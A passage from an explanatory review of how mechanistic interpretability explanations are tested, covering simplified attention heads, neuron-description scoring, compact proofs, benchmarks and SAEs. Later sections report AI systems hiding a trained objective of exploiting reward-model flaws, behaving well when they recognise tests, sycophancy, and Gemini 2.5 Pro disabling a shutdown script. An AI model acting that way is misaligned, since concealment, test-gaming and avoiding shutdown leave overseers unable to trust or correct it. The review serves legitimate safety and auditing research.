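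Their first task was matching brackets. In a string such as "( [ ] )", each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open, and the depth at any point is the number of open brackets. The team trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket and a depth of up to 10. The transformers closed brackets perfectly when the pattern of opening and closing was familiar, and almost perfectly when it was new. Their accuracy was about 75% on more deeply nested strings.

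The team then simplified the second-layer attention head, which finds the bracket to match. A head determines where to attend by comparing a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from each available position.

| Simplification | Familiar patterns | New patterns | Deeper nesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the main directions of the keys and queries | Almost always the same prediction as the original, even with four directions | Worse match | Worse match |
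| Replace each key and query with the nearest of a few typical ones | Fairly close match | Worse match | Worse match |
| Put all attention on the highest-scoring position | Close match | Close match | Slightly more accurate than the original |

A simplification can therefore make a network look worse or better at handling new inputs than it is. The third simplification also matched the original on one kind of new input but differed from it on another, so a simplification that passes one such test may still fail another.

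Friedman and colleagues think the main directions captured coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions between depths. The coarse information was usually enough for familiar strings. The team also chose the directions using strings of depth 10 or less, so they may have discarded directions that the network uses only for deeper strings. Including deeper strings might help, but a feature can be important even if it accounts for little of the variation in activations.

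Plots of the simplified activations suggested that the first layer computes bracket depth and the second attends to the latest open bracket at the same depth. This explanation seems roughly right, but it gives no reason to expect the network to get a quarter of the brackets wrong in deeper strings. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that they had no precise prediction of how the network would represent those depths.

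They found similar gaps in larger networks trained on Java functions to predict the next character of code. The simplified heads agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. There was no clear gap for more deeply nested Java, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. The gap was largest for closing brackets and for names that appeared earlier in the function. Reducing one head, apparently an induction head, to 16 of its 64 dimensions lowered agreement on repeated names to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for other languages.

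All these networks are small, and the team simplified only one component at a time. The gap could be much larger or smaller in a large language model, and simplifying a whole circuit might widen it.

### Scoring a description in words

Researchers can get predictions from a simplified network by running it, but they need a person or a model to turn a label such as "years between 2000 and 2003" into predictions. In 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to do this for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL.

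1. GPT-4 reads texts on which a neuron is highly active and writes a short description of what activates it.
2. Using only the description, GPT-4 predicts how active the neuron will be on each token of some test texts.
3. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted activations $s_i$ and the actual ones $a_i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})(a_i - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}}$$

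A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the neuron's activity, and 0 means they have no linear relationship with it. A wrong description can fail this test, but the choice of texts makes failure less likely. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports that each score used ten texts, five containing the neuron's top activations and five random.

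Suppose GPT-4 describes a neuron as responding to colour words, but the neuron is strongly active on "red", moderately active on texts about traffic lights, and inactive on other colours.

| Texts | Number | Description predicts activity | Neuron is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples, all containing "red" | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Random texts on other subjects | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Texts containing other colours | 15 | 15 | 0 |
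| Texts about traffic lights, with no colour words | 5 | 0 | 5 |

On the first ten texts the description is always right. On all 30, it predicts activity 20 times and is right only 5 times, a precision of 25%. The neuron is active on 10 texts and the description covers 5 of them, a recall of 50%. Random texts rarely expose the problem. If 1% of texts contain a colour other than red, the chance that at least one of five random texts does is only

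$$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 4.9\%$$

Huang and colleagues therefore looked for both kinds of error. To find false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit a description, put them in sentences and checked whether the neuron was active. To find false negatives, they searched a large collection of text for tokens on which the neuron was active, then had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered them.

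One study tested 300 neuron descriptions with scores of at least 0.8, a level that only about 0.6% of neurons reached. Average precision was 64% and average recall was 50%. One neuron described as responding to "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. The descriptions did contain information about their neurons, since the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56 for the correct pairs and 0.00 when descriptions were paired with neurons at random.

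This test treats a neuron as active whenever its activation is above zero, which may be too strict for descriptions written from the strongest examples. A higher threshold might well improve recall, but it could not improve precision, because the neuron would count as active on fewer of the words that fit the description.

Huang and colleagues also used interchange interventions to test whether the descriptions identified neurons the network uses. If certain neurons carry the year in "The year after 2023 is", replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The team ran similar tests on tasks such as converting units, changing the tense of a verb and naming capitals. On most tasks, groups of neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as random groups. Neurons chosen because their activity tracked the relevant words had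 much more effect, so the layers did contain neurons that influenced the output. No single neuron changed the output on any task, which suggests that part of the problem is describing neurons one at a time.

Vague wording makes all these tests easier to pass. More than 30% of the descriptions contained the phrase "related to". It is unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers pasta, so the description looks right if the neuron is active on pasta and isn't clearly wrong if it is inactive.

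Researchers now use similar scores for SAE features, but Heap and colleagues (2025) and Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that such scores can stay high when the network or part of the SAE is random. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) recommend checking the recall of SAE features and following up with interventions. One reason to check recall is feature absorption, in which a general feature is inactive in some cases it should cover. For example, a feature for animals might be inactive on "dog" because a more specific feature for dogs activates instead. The animal feature's top examples would not reveal this gap, because they include only inputs that activate the feature.

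### Rebuilding the mechanism by hand

A more demanding test is to write the proposed mechanism as weights or a program and replace the original part with it. The best-known example is *Curve Circuits* (2021), in which Cammarata and colleagues set the weights of an image network's curve-detecting circuit by hand. Someone must specify every number in the replacement before it can run, whereas a label such as "curve detector" leaves the details to the reader.

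Researchers also need to compare the replacement with ablation, because replacing a part that hardly matters will do little harm however wrong the explanation is. A reasonable score is the share of the damage from ablation that the replacement repairs. Friedman and colleagues' results suggest measuring it on new kinds of input as well as familiar ones.

### Proving a minimum accuracy

An explanation may fail on inputs that a researcher hasn't tested. For a small enough task, an explanation can help prove something about every possible input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of the $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ possible inputs.

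Each network has one attention head, which attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about $e^{1.236} \approx 3.4$. If the input contains 40 and 43, the 43 gets about 41 times as much weight as the 40.

To turn this explanation into a proof, Gross and colleagues write a calculation that takes a network's weights and returns a lower bound on its accuracy, and they prove that the bound holds for any weights. A wrong explanation can therefore weaken the bound but cannot make it false. At one extreme, the calculation could always return 0%, which is true but useless. At the other, it could run the network on all 16.8 million inputs, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a lot of computing and requires no understanding of how the network works.

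An explanation lets us check fewer cases. Gross and colleagues prove that, for networks of this type, they only need to check inputs with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). If the network is right on (5, 5, 30, 12), (9, 9, 30, 12) and the few other inputs the proof requires, it must also be right on (5, 9, 30, 12). The number of cases then grows with $64^3$ instead of $64^4$. Proofs that need less computation skip more cases by assuming the worst possible value for anything the explanation doesn't cover.

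| Proof | Estimated operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to skip further cases | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for adding worst cases | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The trick in the last row shows how knowledge about a network can improve a bound with almost no extra computation. Suppose a proof needs the smallest possible value of $f(y) + g(y, z)$, where $f(0) = 0$, $f(1) = 10$, $g(0, z)$ is 9 or 11, and $g(1, z)$ is −1 or 1. Minimising the two terms separately gives $0 + (-1) = -1$, which is far too low because it sets $y$ to 0 in one term and 1 in the other. If we know that $g$ depends mainly on $y$, we can move its average for each $y$ into the first term. The first term is then always 10 and what remains of $g$ is never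 below −1, so the bound is 9, which is the true minimum.

Getting a tight bound with little computation requires knowledge of the network. Achieving only one of the two does not, since running every input gives a perfect bound and a bound of 0% takes no computation. Gross and colleagues also compared proofs of the same type across networks. Proofs that assume a number's attention weight depends only on its size generally gave tighter bounds for networks where this was closer to true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore regard compact proofs as a way to evaluate any causal-mechanistic explanation for both accuracy and simplicity.

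The method stops scaling when small errors accumulate. Any simplified account of a matrix leaves out apparently random variation. In a real network the resulting errors mostly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for them all adding up in the same direction. For example, 100 independent errors of +1 or −1 typically add up to about 10 in either direction, while the worst case is 100. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel, and suggest settling for estimates of the typical case.

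The networks in these proofs have only one layer and no MLPs, and the proofs led to no major new insights. A proof also needs an exact definition of the inputs and the right answers, and it doesn't cover inputs outside that definition. Such a definition exists for finding the largest of four numbers, but not for most of what people ask language models to do.

### The group-composition dispute

Compact proofs have helped settle a disagreement about networks that combine permutations. A permutation is a way of rearranging objects, and applying one after another always gives another permutation. The 120 permutations of five objects form a mathematical group. Each network has one hidden layer, takes two permutations, $a$ and $b$, and outputs a logit for each of the 120 possible answers.

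Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks multiply matrices. Mathematicians can represent each permutation $g$ by a matrix $\rho(g)$ such that combining permutations corresponds to multiplying their matrices. On this account, the network computes $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$ and then gives each candidate answer $c$ the logit

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big) = \mathrm{tr}\,\rho(abc^{-1})$$

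Here $c^{-1}$ reverses $c$, and the trace (tr) is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is largest when $c = ab$, because $abc^{-1}$ then leaves everything in place. Adding hours on a clock works the same way, except that the matrices are rotations, whose trace is twice the cosine of the angle. For 7 + 8, the candidate 3 leaves no rotation and scores 2, while the candidate 4 leaves a rotation of 30° and scores about 1.73.

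The evidence looked strong. In the main network, two such representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the logits. For the more important one, removing the part of the hidden activations that corresponded to $\rho(ab)$ raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. The team also replaced the relevant neurons with the exact entries of the $\rho(ab)$ matrices, and the loss fell by 70%. Because this replacement supplies the product directly, it supports the claim that the output layer uses $\rho(ab)$ but doesn't show how the hidden layer computes it.

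In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same task and architecture but reached a different conclusion. They found that most neurons sort permutations into classes called cosets. One such class contains every permutation that moves object 1 to position 5.

Suppose that a neuron tests whether $ab$ belongs to this class, where $b$ acts first. Permutation $b$ moves object 1 to some intermediate position, and $a$ moves whatever is in one particular position to position 5. The answer is yes exactly when those two positions are the same. The neuron can check this by giving the five positions the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, adding the value for $b$ and subtracting the value for $a$. The sum $s$ is zero only if the positions match. A neuron of this type outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$, which is $s$ if $s$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so it can't distinguish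 zero from a negative sum. A second neuron with the signs reversed solves this, because

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-s) = |s|$$

When this is above zero, the network can rule out every answer that moves object 1 to position 5. The 25 combinations of object and position together identify the permutation. Stander and colleagues supported their account with causal experiments, but remarked on how hard it was to be confident in a conclusion even in such a simple setting.

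Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described real properties of the neurons. (This is a different team from the Wu and colleagues who rejected the term "illusion" for patching results.) Both descriptions left out a small set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange. With four objects, the vectors can be the corners of a tetrahedron, and each permutation turns or reflects it so that its corners change places. With five objects, they can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

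If $B$ is such a set and $v$ is a fixed vector, each group of neurons computes

$$f(c \mid a, b) = -\sum_{p,\,q \in B} p^\top \rho(c)\, q \;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[p^\top \rho(a)\, v - v^\top \rho(b)\, q\big]$$

Because the matrices only rearrange the vectors in $B$, relabelling them gives

$$f(c \mid a, b) = -\sum_{p,\,q \in B} p^\top \rho(a^{-1}cb^{-1})\, q \;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[v^\top (p - q)\big]$$

When $c$ is the right answer, $a^{-1}cb^{-1}$ is the identity, so the first factor is $p^\top q$. This factor is largest when $p = q$, but the ReLU is then zero, so the right answer avoids the largest penalties, while wrong answers generally do not.

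Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's weights have this form exactly when they satisfy both earlier descriptions. Chughtai and colleagues had been puzzled that, over 50 training runs, networks learned one representation with 4×4 matrices much more often than another with matrices of the same size. The new account explains this by the number of neurons each representation needs. The smallest suitable set has 5 vectors for the first and 10 for the second, and a complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair, so the first takes at least 25 neurons and the second at least 100. The frequencies were already public, so this was not a true prediction, but Wu and colleagues developed their account by studying the weights, and it fits the frequencies well.

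Wu and colleagues compared the explanations by training 100 networks on permutations of five objects and turning each explanation into a proof. The proof builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates how far this network scores the right answer above the runner-up, and how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is 5 and the difference is at most 3, the real network must also be right. If the difference could be 6, the proof doesn't count that input as correct, even if the real network gets it right.

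| Proof based on | Average proven accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| The unified explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| The coset explanation | 0% | Not stated |

The accuracy proved using the unified explanation averaged 50.4%, but it was near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. The team inspected the failures and found that many of those networks departed from the explanation, for example because some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Among the 55 networks without such departures, the average was 91.7%. The original matrix account did not yield a useful bound either, because it leaves out how the hidden layer multiplies the matrices.

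The causal experiments had been less informative. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network they knew did not fit the coset explanation, the results pointed in the same direction as before. An explanation could therefore pass those tests without being true of the network.

However, a bound of 0% isn't strong evidence against an explanation. Wu and colleagues had to translate the coset account into a proof themselves, and they acknowledge that they may have made more pessimistic assumptions than necessary. The account also identified a real property of the neurons, but the bound doesn't reflect this.

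Wu and colleagues stated exactly how the two sets of observations fit together, so Lan and colleagues seem too pessimistic when they describe the dispute as one between two partly correct accounts that were not comparable because of their methods. But even with the unified account, Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the 100 networks, although all 100 gave the right answer on every input and had both of the properties that the earlier teams described.

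## How do methods fare against known answers and practical tasks?

Researchers can test how far to trust a method by using it on a system they already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording simulated the chip from an early Atari games console and applied standard neuroscience methods to it.

The chip has 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording removed each one in turn and checked whether three games, including Donkey Kong, would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered for only one or two games. Engineers know that no transistor is specific to a game, because transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that any program can use. A neuroscientist who saw only these results might still have reported finding a "Donkey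 Kong transistor".

Other methods also found patterns that were real but easy to misread. The activity of a few transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none is directly involved in setting it. An analysis of which signals help predict other signals found some true connections between parts of the chip but missed others. Another method recovered the chip's clock signal, which reveals little about how the chip processes information.

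A chip differs from a brain or a neural network, and Jonas and Kording studied only the start-up of three complicated programs. They suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Interpretability researchers can often do something similar, for instance by running a network only on IOI sentences. Even so, Jonas and Kording had the same complete access to the chip as interpretability researchers have to their networks, and this was not enough to understand it.

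### Writing a mechanism into a network

Researchers can measure how often a method misses a real mechanism by testing it on models whose mechanisms are known, which a null control doesn't allow. The most direct way to get such a model is to write the mechanism as a short program and turn it into transformer weights with a compiler such as *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023).

One of Tracr's example programs, which Miller and colleagues studied, calculates the share of characters so far that are "x". For the text "xacx", an MLP layer marks each "x", giving 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr assigns each variable its own dimension in the residual stream, so anyone can check whether a method has found the right parts.

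Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and no two variables share a direction, whereas trained networks seem to represent many features with overlapping directions. A method could do well on a compiled network by exploiting this tidiness.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, wanted networks with a known circuit and more natural weights. They trained 86 small transformers to follow circuits chosen in advance, 85 of them from Tracr programs and one a simplified IOI circuit. An existing method trains a network using interchange interventions, rewarding it when swapping the part assigned to a variable changes the output as the algorithm predicts. This leaves a loophole. Suppose that a network should compute $3x$ in part $A$, but two other parts, $B$ and $C$, each compute $x$, and the output is

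$$A + B - C = 3x + x - x = 3x$$

Swapping $A$ always has the predicted effect, because $B$ and $C$ cancel out. But swapping $B$ alone changes the output, even though the algorithm doesn't use $B$. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a penalty for any change in the output caused by swapping a part outside the circuit.

They then tested five ways of finding circuits on 16 of the networks. ACDC, which intervenes on connections and keeps those that matter, did best, but was statistically indistinguishable from a faster method based on gradients. A randomly chosen ACDC score beat a randomly chosen score from an older method, subnetwork probing, about 74% of the time. Earlier comparisons had found the two about equally good, but those comparisons relied partly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, which may be wrong.

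The fast method is a refinement of edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP doesn't patch each connection separately, but estimates the effect from the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change. If patching changes an activation from $a$ to $a'$, the estimate is

$$f(a') - f(a) \approx (a' - a)\,f'(a)$$

EAP can fail badly when the output has levelled off. If $f(a) = \min(a, 1)$, changing $a$ from 2 to 0 lowers the output by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect. A refinement, integrated gradients, averages the gradient from 2 to 0. The average is 1/2, which gives the correct change of $-2 \times 1/2 = -1$. Plain EAP did poorly on InterpBench, possibly because the benchmark's training method produces networks with very small gradients.

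### A shared benchmark

Researchers used to test new methods on different tasks with different metrics, which made it hard to tell whether the field was improving. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark as a common test. It covers IOI, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions, using GPT-2 small and three newer models with up to 8 billion parameters. For most of the benchmark, the correct explanation is unknown because the models learned their own mechanisms. For one comparison, though, Mueller and colleagues trained a network to contain a known IOI circuit.

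To compare circuit-finding methods fairly, MIB scores circuits of many sizes. Let $f(C_k)$ be the faithfulness of a circuit that contains a share $k$ of the connections, where 0 means that it recovers nothing and 1 that it matches the full model. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Lower scores are better. Random circuits score about 0.75. We would expect that score if circuits recovered nothing up to half the size of the model, the largest size tested before the full model, and recovery then rose steadily to 1 at the full model.

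For the network with a known circuit, MIB reports AUROC, which here is the probability that a method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it.

| Method | CMD for IOI in GPT-2 small (lower is better) | AUROC for the known IOI circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection exactly | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| EAP, replacing activations with averages | 0.29 | 0.78 |
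| EAP, replacing activations with those from a matched sentence | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| The same, with integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |

Exact patching had the best CMD in GPT-2 small but the worst AUROC, ranking the known circuit's connections below the others more often than not. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because exact patching is slow. It also measures each connection separately, so it can miss the effect of changing several together. The comparison involves two networks and only one known circuit, and even random scores, which should average an AUROC of 0.5, came out at 0.44. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that the method with the most faithful circuits is the best at finding the true one.

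CMD is also surprisingly insensitive to small circuits, the ones people can hope to understand. Suppose a method's circuits recover nothing until they contain more than 2% of the connections, then match the model perfectly from 5% on. Its CMD would be about

$$0.02 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.05 - 0.02) = 0.035$$

which is close to the best scores in the table. In GPT-2 small, 2% is about 650 connections. A researcher with a circuit of 100 connections therefore can't infer from a CMD of 0.03 that it explains anything.

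A high AUROC can be misleading too. If 20 of a network's 1,000 connections belong to the circuit, a method that finds 80% of them but wrongly includes 5% of the rest returns 16 real connections and 49 false ones, so about three quarters of its results are wrong.

MIB also tests methods for finding variables, and mostly scores them by interchange-intervention accuracy. For addition, the proposed variable is whether to carry a one. There is a carry in 17 + 25, because the units add up to 12, but not in 30 + 47. If a researcher replaces the activation said to hold the carry in the first sum with the corresponding activation from the second, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

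*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used MIB. The table gives average percentage accuracy across layers of Llama-3.1 8B, with the two competition entries in the last rows.

| What the researcher swaps | Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | Country a city is in | Carrying a one |
|---|---|---|---|
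| The whole activation | 46 | 47 | 35 |
| Selected SAE features | 58 | 50 | 38 |
| Selected neurons | 66 | 53 | 47 |
| Directions found by DAS | 77 | 58 | 54 |
| DAS with a simple nonlinear step in training | not reported | 70 | 53 |
| DAS with a small neural network in training | 81 | 70 | not reported |

DAS has an advantage because it learns its directions from the proposed algorithm, while an SAE learns its features without information about the task. But the researchers used the algorithm to select both the SAE features and the neurons, and the neurons still did better than the SAE features. This is evidence against the idea that SAE features are generally a better unit than neurons for describing a network.

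No one knows whether the low scores for carrying a one mean that the methods missed the variable or that the model adds numbers in some other way. The improvements in the last two rows may not reflect variables that the model actually has. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible nonlinear method may construct a variable itself, as Sutter and colleagues found for IOI. Such a variable would score as well as a real discovery on a benchmark without known answers.

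Contestants improved the circuit scores too, but some of those are also hard to interpret. Combining four methods raised the average faithfulness of IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, across circuit sizes, from 2.30 for the best earlier method to 2.43. Scores above 1 probably mean that the circuits leave out parts that make the right answer less likely, such as the Negative Name Mover Heads. Mueller and colleagues intend this score for finding the parts that help with a task, and recommend CMD for explaining the whole algorithm.

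### Are planted mechanisms too clean?

A method that succeeds on a planted mechanism may not work on one that a network learned by itself. Researchers can't be sure which algorithm a normally trained network learned, but forcing a network to learn a particular one may produce an unnatural result.

Gupta and colleagues tried to measure how unnatural their networks are. The weights they examined were distributed much more like an ordinarily trained network's than like Tracr's, and accuracy also changed more like an ordinary network's when they deleted the parts that ACDC rejected. However, each network is tiny and does only one task. Some parts outside the circuit also affected the output when the team set activations to zero instead of swapping them, so the planted circuits may not fully explain even these small networks.

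Gupta and colleagues argue that InterpBench is still useful because methods that fail on such simple networks won't work on advanced language models. That is plausible for many failures but doesn't always follow. If plain EAP failed because of the unusually small gradients, it may do better on a normal network, and in MIB it scored quite well on CMD. Anyone who uses a planted mechanism to reject a method should check that the failure wasn't caused by how the mechanism was planted. It is safer to rely on results that hold across compiled, planted and natural mechanisms, as the good results for integrated gradients mostly do.

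### Looking for a hidden objective

A more realistic test is to hide an objective in a full-sized language model, as Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score models' answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited flaws it had only read about, which is evidence that it had learned a general objective and not just specific habits.

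Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The successful teams used SAEs, but they also searched the training data and tried to provoke revealing behaviour. Because the same three teams had both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show how much the internal evidence contributed.

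The game also tests a different kind of claim from the circuit benchmarks. The teams had to discover the model's objective, but they didn't need to know which components were responsible for it. A method with many false alarms can be good enough for finding leads, since the teams could then confirm the objective in other ways. For example, an SAE feature might point them towards the right documents even if its label was inaccurate.

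*AuditBench* (2026) expands the game into a benchmark of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it doesn't disclose when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. It did best with tools that generated varied prompts, although tools that examined the models' internals sometimes helped. Some tools that produced good evidence on their own did not make the agent more successful. The difficulty also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, so the objection about planted circuits applies here too.

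### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

Usefulness is another possible test, since a correct account of what a network represents should help people detect or change its behaviour. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes trained on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with ordinary probes on 113 classification tasks. They chose difficult conditions in which SAEs might help, such as scarce data and wrong labels. SAE probes did better on some tasks, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods and using held-out data to choose among them all gave no consistent improvement.

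With 113 tasks, even a useless method will win some by luck, so a researcher who reported only the wins could make SAEs look valuable.

Google DeepMind had similar results with SAEs. Its researchers expected a classifier using a few understandable features to cope better with unfamiliar inputs, but it largely did not. SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, according to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). In March 2025 the company announced that it was lowering the priority of SAE research.

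AxBench, a benchmark from the same year, tested whether methods could detect a concept in a text and make a model write about it. SAEs were not competitive at either task. Asking the model in the prompt to write about the concept worked best for the second task. The best detection method used a direction calculated from labelled examples (the average activation with the concept minus the average without it).

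These comparisons all concern concepts that the researcher can name in advance. A method that uses labelled examples has an advantage over an SAE, which has to find the concept without them. The DeepMind team still considers SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as a hidden goal. Later results have mostly increased doubts about what SAE features are. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that several types of SAE miss most of the known features in artificial data, and MIB found that SAE features had no advantage over neurons in real models.

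### Why useful and true can come apart

Success at a practical task is weaker evidence for an explanation than it seems. To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of a direction $v$ to an activation $h$:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha v$$

Steering adds a vector $\alpha v$ to a model's activations. If the change is small, its effect on an output is about $\alpha\,(g \cdot v)$, where $g$ is the output's gradient with respect to those activations. For any vector $u$ at right angles to $g$, steering with $v + u$ has about the same effect on this output, because $g \cdot u = 0$. A successful steering experiment with one output in Gemma-2-2B therefore tests $v$ along only one of 2,304 dimensions, and many directions with quite different meanings would have passed the same test.

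In 2025, Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour. The company's researchers also found that the model had become much better at recognising tests. When they subtracted a direction representing this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

The obvious explanation is that the model had been behaving well because it knew it was being tested, but the direction might also carry something else, such as general caution, and removing that could produce the same rise. One could distinguish these explanations by checking whether removing the direction also makes the model less careful when there is no sign of a test, and whether random directions of the same length have a similar effect. Either way, the experiment showed that a score of 0% was not enough to conclude that the model would behave well.

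A true explanation can also be useless in practice. The Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small do copy names, but completing sentences about Mary and John has no practical use. Even for an important behaviour, an engineer may find that rewording the prompt works better than changing a well-understood component. Hase and colleagues' results on editing facts suggest something similar, since knowing where tracing locates a fact hardly helped to predict where an edit would work. A method that performs worse than prompting may therefore still have produced a correct explanation, although there is one less reason to fund it.

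### Pragmatic or ambitious?

Researchers draw different conclusions from these results. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind no longer aim for near-complete reverse engineering and now favour what they call a pragmatic approach. They start with a problem that matters for safety, choose a task on which they can measure success today, and try the simplest method first. They think they learned little from much of their 2024 SAE work because they measured how well SAEs reconstructed activations without knowing how much error would be acceptable for any given purpose.

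One of the team's examples required no analysis of activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown came first, the model always allowed it. This supports confusion as the explanation, although a model that was acting to avoid shutdown might also obey a clearer order.

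The pragmatic approach makes it harder to mistake an appealing explanation for progress, but results on a measurable task can also mislead. Nanda and colleagues point out that a lie detector could score well by catching only models that openly write about their plans to lie, and would then miss real deception. They recommend regularly checking whether the task is still a good proxy for the real problem.

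Supporters of the ambitious programme still want to describe in full how a network computes its outputs. They can argue that people rarely foresee the uses of basic science, so demanding measurable results within weeks would rule out the most important discoveries. Nanda and colleagues accept that this might be right and want part of the field to continue this work. They disagree with its supporters about how many people should do it, because they think its intellectual appeal already draws researchers in.

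Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers that advanced models are complex systems, like the weather, which nobody predicts by following each molecule. The weights of such a model take up terabytes. If a paragraph could explain its behaviour, they reason, a far smaller model would probably do the same job. A short explanation would therefore have to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons and use these to control models directly.

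This is a good argument against a short explanation of everything a model does. It is weaker against explanations of single behaviours, which don't need to compress the whole model. The work on compact proofs gives it some support even there, because Gross and colleagues could prove much less accuracy when they relied on shorter explanations. But Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim that the returns so far have been "roughly nonexistent" is too strong, because three teams had just used SAEs, among other tools, to find a hidden objective. The later Sonnet 4.5 experiment partly supports each side. It used a model's internals to correct a misleading safety test, but it did so with a single direction, much as Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, and without a circuit.

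Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, defends the field against several such criticisms. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and biologists have not given up on understanding living things. He also credits interpretability with improving models, citing the discovery of induction heads, which led to better designs for a different type of language model. This is evidence that the discovery was useful, even if induction heads don't drive most few-shot learning, a stronger claim that Yin and Steinhardt later challenged.

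Potts concedes the point about safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users excessively in 2025, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the training and the instructions. As far as the public knows, no one needed to analyse the model's circuits. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large teams trying to make it misbehave, and invest in interpretability for the time when such tests stop working. A model that behaves well because it recognises the test is an early example of such a failure.

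## Can AI agents find and check explanations reliably?

It has usually taken several researchers a long time to work out what each part of a circuit does. An interpretability agent is a language model that does this work by proposing what a component might do, running experiments, revising its hypothesis and writing an explanation. Unlike earlier automated methods, which labelled neurons from a fixed set of texts, an agent also chooses which experiments to run.

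### How an agent explains a circuit

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 and tested whether it could reproduce six published circuit analyses. For each task, they gave the agent 20 example prompts and a list of the published circuit's attention heads and MLP layers. The agent explained these components one at a time and didn't have to find the circuit.

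1. The agent starts with results for ten prompts. They show where a head attends and which tokens its output favours according to the logit lens, a tool that applies the model's final step to an intermediate activation.
2. It writes down several hypotheses that would fit these results.
3. It designs experiments to tell them apart, often with new sentences, and a separate program runs them. The instructions require activation patching, because attention patterns alone don't show cause and effect.
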